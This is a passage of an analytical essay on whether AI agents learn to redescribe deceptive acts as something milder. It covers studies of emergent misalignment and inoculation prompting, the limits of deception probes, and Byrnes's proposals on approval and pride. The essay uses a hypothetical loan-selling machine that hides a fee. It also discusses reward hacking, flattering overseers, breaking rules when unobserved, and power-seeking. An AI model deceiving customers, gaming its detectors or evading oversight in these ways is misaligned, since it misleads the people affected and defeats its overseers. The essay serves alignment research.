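or about 82%. If the user asked for the code, it stays at 10%, because both kinds of assistant would have written it equally often. A network in training doesn't carry out this calculation, but its training may push it in a similar direction. Tan and colleagues think that a prompt which makes the conduct less surprising reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

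The salesman's new phrase helps because it is kinder, but the prompt that Tan and colleagues used most, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", sharply reduced emergent misalignment without being a euphemism. For these models, a description apparently doesn't need to excuse the conduct, as long as it explains it.

The researchers also supplied the convenient description, as Diener's experimenters did when they called aggression a game. The models did not look for one themselves. When developers say that reward hacking is allowed, this may also be true, in which case a model that stops treating it as cheating has reclassified it honestly. These studies therefore support the claim that learning depends on how an act is represented, but not the claim that a model will find a milder representation by itself.

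Changing the description may also hide the wider effects instead of preventing them. Dubiński and colleagues retested an earlier method, in which a model trains on the same insecure code but the user says the code is for teaching. They asked the trained models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and had other models judge the answers. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the questions alone, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing teaching materials, similar to the notes in training. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note.

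Other inoculated models showed the same pattern, even when the cue was harmless or meant the opposite of the training prompt. Some models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers when told to be honest and direct. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that described this behaviour. Repeating that prompt after training led to misaligned answers about 12% of the time when the model had trained on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, and about 22% of the time when it had trained on another model's answers. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic had also found context-dependent misalignment in a model after further training.

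If people learn in a similar way, a salesman who thinks of leaving out the fee as keeping things simple may be less likely to start cheating on his expenses than one who thinks of himself as a cheat. He would still leave out the fee, and his dishonesty might still spread to situations that resemble a sales pitch. No experiment described here tested this in people.

### The shortage of clear cases

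Researchers need a way to recognize deception inside a model before they can say it has stopped representing its acts as deception. That requires examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are lacking for deception that is strategic and not just a learned reflex.

Behaviour that misleads people may not be strategic. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

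Models may also be role-playing. In one test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but also described itself snapping to attention with a face like a mask, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It is unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone, because it may have been saying false things as an actor does on stage.

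A prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to convince otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be training a lie detector on a sincere mistake.

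One remedy is to look for statements that a model believes are false, rather than for an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this could help, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. It would also miss the salesman at first, because he leaves out the fee without saying anything false. A reviewer could then ask him whether the customer knows about the fee, but would need to tell whether he believed his answer.

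Researchers could instead use only cases where the chain of thought openly states a plan to deceive. These labels would be fairly reliable, but a detector trained on them might recognize only deception that the model puts into words. This is a particular problem here because redescription removes those words. Researchers can also train a model to hold a chosen belief and then contradict it, but they still have to check that the model really acquired the belief. In realistic work, a model's actions can contradict its statements, though apparent deception often has several possible explanations.

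Smith and colleagues argue that, without better examples, nobody can test whether detectors trained on simpler cases work on strategic deception. They don't claim that the detectors will fail.

A model that deceives people may have no single internal sign of deception. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect such moves, although the program may contain nothing that represents "discovered attack" and may simply find each one by searching through possible moves. Similarly, a model could deceive people repeatedly without ever representing its acts as deception, and it would then be wrong to say that it had stopped representing them that way.

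Suppose developers at the bank train a probe on examples of lying. As they train the machine to be honest, the probe responds less and less, but customers still don't hear about the fee. The machine may now describe the omission to itself in milder terms. Or the probe may have learned to recognize role-play rather than lying, and it responds less because the machine no longer treats its work as a story. The omission may also have become a habit, like the dog's whining. Or the machine may have come to believe that customers already know about the fee, in which case it is mistaken rather than deceptive.

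The developers could learn more by changing the situation, as Smith and colleagues recommend. They could tell the machine that some customers already know about the fee and see whether it mentions the fee freely to them. If it does, and hides the fee only from customers who don't know, it is probably keeping track of what customers believe, whatever it calls its conduct. The developers would have to vary the wording to check that it wasn't just responding to a familiar phrase. To show that it had once classed the omission as deception and no longer did, they would also need a reliable measure of how it represented the omission before training.

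## What helps people and agents face an unwelcome description

People sometimes face unwelcome facts about what they are doing. Most people in the pooled experiments did not avoid easily available information about how their choices affected others, though 40% did. Some salesmen mention the fee, and some engineers find the flaw in their own widget before anyone builds it. Byrnes has to explain these cases too, because he holds that the thought "I might be wrong" is often unpleasant and that brains tend to drop unpleasant thoughts.

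*[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* accepts that anxiety makes some people check their plans, but doesn't consider it a good strategy. It puts more weight on two other approaches. The first is to make being wrong less unpleasant. People can avoid building their identity around their opinions, or work out in advance how they would cope if a cherished belief proved false. The second is to make checking more attractive. People can spend time with others who admire the habit, or come to see themselves as someone who always asks why a plan might fail.

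In the earlier example, the engineer's curiosity about the hinge was worth +1 and the thought of a failed widget −5, so the total was −4 and she dropped the question. If her company stops blaming designers for early mistakes and the −5 becomes −2, the total is −1 and she still drops it. If she also takes pride in checking her work, and that pride is worth +2, the total rises to +1 and she keeps thinking about the hinge.

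Making a thought about one's own conduct less unpleasant can make bad conduct easier to continue. The loan-selling machine's honest plan scored 6, and its deceptive plan scored 10 minus a penalty of 15. If the designers cut the penalty to 3, the deceptive plan scores 7 even when it is labeled as deception, so the machine chooses it without a euphemism. An engineer who can bear to find a flaw will probably fix it, since she wants the widget to work, but a salesman who can bear to think "I am misleading her" still needs a reason to mention the fee.

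The two ingredients weaken different premises of the argument that an agent will learn to redescribe its acts. If a thought hurts less, changing it brings less relief, so the agent has less reason to learn to change how it represents its acts. An agent that takes pride in checking looks for cases it has missed, which weakens the premise that nothing reliably corrects the detector.

### Why people are honest with themselves about umbrellas

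Byrnes thinks people often pick up the habit of checking without deliberate effort, as they do with umbrellas. They learn from getting wet because the harm comes quickly, falls on the person who made the mistake, and happens often enough. People don't get this kind of feedback in politics, though Byrnes suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could help a little by making false beliefs cost money.

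The salesman would struggle to learn this way because his customer discovers the fee in the second year, if at all, and by then he may have moved to another branch. The bank could shorten the delay by phoning each customer the next day to ask what she expects to pay in the second year, and cutting his commission if she gets it wrong. His beliefs about which customers had understood would soon become quite accurate.

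Such a call would undermine two premises, because it would correct mistakes from outside and make deception less profitable, so he would lose less by giving it up. But he would be learning only about the answer to one question. He might mention the fee just before she left, so that she remembered it the next morning, and hurry her past the penalty for early repayment. He could still think of this as keeping it simple.

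### Acceptance and commitment therapy

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) tries to reduce experiential avoidance directly. It aims to build psychological flexibility through six processes, which include accepting unpleasant thoughts and feelings, loosening the hold a thought has on someone ("defusion"), working out what one values, and committing to act on it. The woman with the unopened bank statement might learn to notice "I'm hopeless with money" as a thought she is having, let herself feel the dread, and open the envelope because she wants to keep her flat.

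ACT helps people, though estimates of how much vary. Gloster, Walder and colleagues (2020), in *The empirical status of acceptance and commitment therapy*, reviewed 20 meta-analyses covering 12,477 participants and found it effective for every condition they examined, including anxiety, depression, substance use and pain. *The efficacy of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* (2014) is less favourable, reporting an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations across 60 randomized trials, down from 0.68 in a 2008 analysis, and no significant improvement in the quality of the trials. Online versions seem to help less. Two meta-analyses of online ACT, listed in *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions*, found effects on anxiety of 0.24 and 0.30.

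In *The Efficacy of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Transitional-Age Youth*, Keulen, Deković and colleagues (2025) combined 65 randomized trials of the therapy (ACT), covering 5,283 participants whose average age was between about 15 and 25. ACT's overall effect size was 0.72, but they rated the quality of the evidence as very low because many trials had a high risk of bias and the results varied widely. ACT did better than a waiting list or the usual treatment, but no better than cognitive behavioural therapy, other treatments, or control conditions such as an educational programme.

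These trials measured outcomes such as symptoms, well-being and coping. They did not test whether people became more willing to admit that they had treated someone badly, so applying the results to the salesman requires a further assumption.

### Does less avoidance explain the benefit?

In theory, acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) makes people feel better by reducing avoidance. *Examining domains of psychological flexibility and inflexibility as treatment mechanisms* (Macri and Rogge, 2024) analysed 67 studies with 9,123 participants. Experiential avoidance fell after ACT, even compared with other active treatments, though the effects were weaker in that comparison. Changes in flexibility and inflexibility, including avoidance, were associated with drops in distress. *Effect of acceptance and commitment therapy for adolescent depression* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly found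 that improvements in flexibility predicted reductions in depression.

Like the questionnaire studies, this doesn't show whether avoidance causes distress or the reverse. Macri and Rogge recommend measuring both repeatedly during treatment, which would help to show which changes first.

Johannsen, Nissen and colleagues (2022), in *Mediators of acceptance and mindfulness-based therapies for anxiety and depression*, estimated how much of the benefit of these therapies comes through their supposed mechanisms. They found a pooled mediating effect of *r* = 0.145, which counts as small to medium. That figure combines acceptance with mindful attention and "decentering", which is roughly the ability to observe one's thoughts from a distance, so acceptance alone may account for less.

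Some of the results are also fragile. *Effect of acceptance and commitment therapy for depressive disorders* pooled five trials that measured psychological flexibility and found no significant advantage for ACT (a difference of 1.85 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.13 to 8.83). When the researchers removed one trial, whose patients also had physical disabilities, the difference rose to 4.84 points and became clearly significant. There may have been good reason to remove that trial, but the significant result depends on leaving it out.

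A more basic problem is measurement. If a questionnaire about avoidance largely measures distress, as critics say of the AAQ-II, its scores will fall when people feel better. McLoughlin and Roche (2023), in *ACT*, argue that most studies of ACT's core process have used invalid measures. The questionnaires also differ in content. *Examining item content across nine psychological inflexibility scales* uses the Jaccard index to compare the topics they cover, dividing the number of topics that two scales share by the number that appear in either. Two scales that each cover ten topics and share two would score 2/18, or about 0.11. The nine scales overlapped very weakly, so pooling their results may combine measures of different things.

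The comparison with CBT also counts somewhat against the theory. CBT is based on a different theory of why it works, and if it helps just as much, part of ACT's effect may come from something they share, such as a sympathetic therapist. Alternatively, CBT may reduce avoidance too, since therapists who use it often ask people to face what they fear.

*Do Acceptance‐ and Mindfulness‐Based Interventions Improve Psychological Flexibility* covers 60 trials with 6,692 people in chronic pain. Their acceptance rose by 0.41 to 0.77 standard deviations, depending on when the researchers measured it. Their contact with their values and their commitment to acting on them did not improve significantly. This matters more for the salesman than whether people feel better, because these are the processes that would lead him from bearing the thought "I am misleading her" to mentioning the fee. However, only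 four trials measured each of these processes, so a real improvement could have gone undetected, and the certainty of all the evidence was low or very low.

The premise is that agents learn to influence how they represent their acts. People keep that ability in acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), but they practice leaving a painful description as it is.

### Answering to someone whose views are unknown

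Having to explain oneself can also help. In 1983, Philip Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on controversial political issues. Some expected to justify their views to a liberal, some to a conservative, some to a person whose politics they didn't know, and some to nobody. People who knew the listener's politics tended to shift their stated views towards the listener's, while those who expected a listener with unknown politics gave more complex answers and considered more than one side.

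Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people more self-critical. People need to know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how the person reached the judgement. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. The review was narrative, so it doesn't give an average effect size.

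The salesman usually answers to a manager who wants sales. He knows what the manager would like to hear, and they talk after the customer has signed. An auditor might make him think harder if he knew in advance that she would ask how he had decided what to leave out, and if he couldn't guess her opinion of short pitches. Even then, he might only prepare a more balanced account for her. Tetlock's volunteers may partly have been protecting themselves against criticism from any direction.

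The auditor, like the phone call to the customer, would provide the outside correction that is missing according to the fourth premise. A machine that sold thousands of loans would be harder to keep uncertain about what reviewers accept, because it would learn from each review.

### Affirming something else

Self-affirmation can make an unwelcome fact less threatening. Before hearing the fact, people typically write for a few minutes about something else they value, such as their family. According to the psychologist Claude Steele's theory, they then feel secure enough in themselves that they don't need to reject the fact.

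Sherman, Nelson and Steele tested this in 2000 with a report linking caffeine to breast cancer. As in Kunda's experiment, women who drank coffee tended to dismiss the report, but those who had first affirmed an important value were more accepting. In 2015, Epton and colleagues combined many studies of health messages and found that self-affirmation increased acceptance of the message by 0.17 standard deviations, intentions to change by 0.14, and changes in behaviour by 0.32. These effects are all small, and if acceptance produces the change in behaviour, it is odd that the effect on behaviour is the largest.

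Self-affirmation has a worse record outside health. In 2022, Lyons and colleagues reported studies by separate research teams on whether it changes political attitudes, factual beliefs or hostility to the other side. It consistently had little effect. In American schools, where researchers have used the exercise to narrow racial gaps in achievement, Hanselman and colleagues repeated a large, successful trial in the same setting with the same procedures. They found no benefit and could rule out one larger than 0.10 standard deviations. No existing theory about when self-affirmation works explained the difference between the two trials.

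Like acceptance, self-affirmation is meant to reduce an agent's need to influence descriptions of itself. If it works at all on people like the salesman, the effect is probably small.

### Rewarding honesty instead of punishing deception

The most obvious counterpart for a brain-like AGI is to reward honest acts instead of penalizing deceptive ones. Byrnes has suggested this as a way to make it less unpleasant to ask whether a plan is deceptive.

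In the loan example, the detector subtracted 15 times *m*, where *m* measured how well the machine's description matched "deception". Suppose the designers instead add 15 times (1 − *m*), so that a plan earns the full reward when its description doesn't match "deception" at all.

| Plan | Score with the penalty | Score with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 21 |
| Deceptive, described as deception | −5 | 10 |
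| Deceptive, redescribed (*m* = 0.2) | 6.5 | 21.5 |

Every score rises by 15, so a machine that compares all three plans still redescribes the deceptive plan and collects most of the reward for honesty. A machine that carries out the first plan with a positive score does worse than before, because it now accepts even the plainly deceptive one.

The machine now has less reason to avoid checking whether its plan is honest, because the question brings a reward to mind. It may therefore find some of the detector's misses itself, which weakens the premise that nothing reliably corrects the detector. This benefit could fade, because a machine that had come to expect the reward might find its absence as unwelcome as a punishment.

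Byrnes raises a more serious objection in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. He expects the robot to develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules" rather than pride in following them. That desire would leave it free to break the rules when nobody was watching.

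In the comments under *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a reader proposed training AIs to be averse to risk and paying them for good work, so that they would prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that this could also make them flatter people. In his example, an AI is paid if its advice sounds good, so giving honest advice, which may be unwelcome, puts the payment at risk. An AI that prefers a safe payment to rebellion will tend, for the same reason, to prefer it to honesty. The reader disputed the probabilities in the example, but if nobody can check the advice in time, the payment can only depend on how the advice sounds.

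### Making honesty part of the agent's self-image

Byrnes thinks people who take pride in honesty get this pride mostly from Approval Reward. A person's brain produces a positive reward when a friend is paying attention to them and seems pleased with them, and a negative reward when the friend seems displeased. Imagining an absent friend's reaction also triggers the signal.

In *6 reasons*, Byrnes points out that a person's own reward function can, in a sense, read their mind, which their friends can't do. It can therefore reward them for wanting the right things as well as for doing them. A simpler learner that wants commissions will also want to keep wanting them, because the desire helps it get more, whereas a person can want commissions and be ashamed of how much they want them.

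Pride matters for the premise that redescribing an act is often easier than giving up what it would bring. Byrnes thinks that someone saving money to buy a car in three months feels proud of the plan from the start, so the unpleasant task has an immediate reward as well as a distant one. A salesman who mentions the fee may lose the commission, but he can feel proud straight away, which makes up for some of that loss. However, he can feel the same pride after redescribing what he did, unless he is proud of checking.

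An agent could acquire this pride by admiring people who value honesty. In *Notes*, Byrnes calls this the "person-first" pathway and gives the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur because his friends think wine connoisseurs are wonderful. Designers could choose whose approval a machine cares about, such as that of a scrupulous man called Hugh, but they would have much less control over how it earned that approval. The acts Hugh praised would all involve him expressing approval, but only some would be honest, so Byrnes expects the machine to learn to come across well to Hugh.

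He also thinks that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than being honest, much as he expects a machine to learn about getting caught before it learns not to mislead. The machine has to predict Hugh's immediate reaction, which depends on how the machine comes across.

Byrnes doubts whether such pride would survive a large difference in power, and he argues both sides in an imaginary dialogue. People can be moved by what a cartoon character or Jesus would think of them, and they can't manipulate either into approving. On the other hand, people sometimes start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power, which suggests that pride needs occasional contact with real people who might object. Byrnes's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in his view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that pride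 can survive great power, but only if it develops in the right way.

The same dialogue includes a worry about shifting norms. Suppose the bank's machine wants sales and also wants to respect the bank's standards of honesty. Over several years, each new script might leave out slightly more than the last, until staff and customers regard a pitch that doesn't mention the fee as normal. The machine would never have broken a standard, and everyone would describe the omission as "keeping it simple". Byrnes's optimist replies that a machine that cared about honesty would foresee this pattern and object to it. Byrnes considers the drift a real danger but not inevitable. He says designers would have to balance the machine's desires correctly, but he doesn't know what the right balance is.

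Nobody yet knows how to build Approval Reward into a machine. Byrnes says that researchers haven't worked out all the details of how it works in people, and that a machine trained by reinforcement learning won't have it unless programmers deliberately put it in. Approval Reward also does little to keep desires stable, because people generally come to want whatever would impress those they admire. If the machine came to admire successful salesmen, its idea of honesty could shift toward theirs.

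### Starting from a dislike of confusion

In *Notes*, Byrnes prefers another route, which he calls "desire-first". Bob loves drinking wine, and the pride comes later. Byrnes suggests two ways this could happen. Bob may come to admire other people who talk enthusiastically about wine, because the subject excites him. He then imagines what they would think of him, and Approval Reward makes him proud of his own knowledge. Or his thoughts about his own enjoyment may affect his thoughts about other people's, so that sharing the interest feels like pleasing them.

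Byrnes once explained the second mechanism as Bob's mistaken assumption that others like what he likes, which an intelligent machine would soon correct. Byrnes now leans towards thinking the mechanism involves some kind of cross-talk between thoughts and no false belief, in which case it might last. He is still quite uncertain, and he considers the question important.

To produce honesty in this way, designers would start with an agent that hates confusion and delights in understanding. It would come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then to take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes believes his own scrupulousness about honesty developed this way, but that is one person's introspection, and he admits that he may like the idea because it is familiar.

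A dislike of confusion could raise the penalty for redescribing a plan, which would weaken the same premise that pride weakens. In the loan example with no risk of being caught, the redescribed plan beat the honest one only because the penalty for finding and keeping up a milder description was as low as 0.5. If vague language bothered the machine enough to raise this penalty to 1.5, the redescribed plan would score 10 − 3 − 1.5 = 5.5, and the honest plan would win.

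But the salesman knows exactly what the loan costs, and only the customer is confused about it. Any agent with goals has reason to avoid being confused itself, as Byrnes acknowledges, but this gives it no reason to care whether others are confused. The effect on honesty therefore depends entirely on the social half of the mechanism. A precise machine might also find a precise description that suited it, such as "I answered every question she asked".

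Byrnes raises another objection himself. He says that if he knew about algorithms but nothing about people, he would never propose making an AI honest by combining a set of social rewards with a love of resolving confusion and waiting for the two to interact. The pessimist in his dialogue compares the plan to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple task through an absurdly long chain of steps. The pessimist doubts that the plan would remain stable when the AI faced new technology, gained far more power than the people around it, or became able to modify itself. The optimist answers that the plan may seem convoluted only because nobody has found the right way to think about it. Byrnes hopes to find a simpler framework that makes it obvious why the plan works, but he doesn't have one.

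He still bases his favourite plan on this pathway. The plan is for an AGI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" to study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it finds, welcome or not. He says he expects the plan to fail, but the alternatives he can think of seem even worse.

### Changing the self-concept directly

All these methods shape an agent's motives from outside and leave the result partly to chance. Byrnes has also hoped that researchers could use interpretability tools, which help them work out what a network represents, to find the agent's concept of itself and then act directly on what it wants to want. For example, designers might strengthen the link between "me" and "someone who checks whether customers understand". He had no plan for doing this and thought it would be very hard. In *Notes*, he asks whether there should be a pathway to pride in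 which programmers intervene like this, and what it would look like, but leaves both questions open.

If it worked, it would address the premise that the agent influences its own descriptions, by giving the agent a motive not to use that influence to excuse itself. The vegetarian who notices she has begun to count chicken stock as vegetarian has such a motive.

The main objection is that designers would need to find the right concepts in a world-model that the machine built for itself. A probe for deception can respond to role-play instead, and a probe for the self might similarly detect the machine's idea of how it appears to customers, or of the assistant described in its instructions. The machine would also keep learning after the change, so designers would face the updating dilemma again, this time over the concept of the self.

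Even an accurate change wouldn't be enough if designers linked "me" to "honest" without also linking "honest" to what the customer ends up believing.
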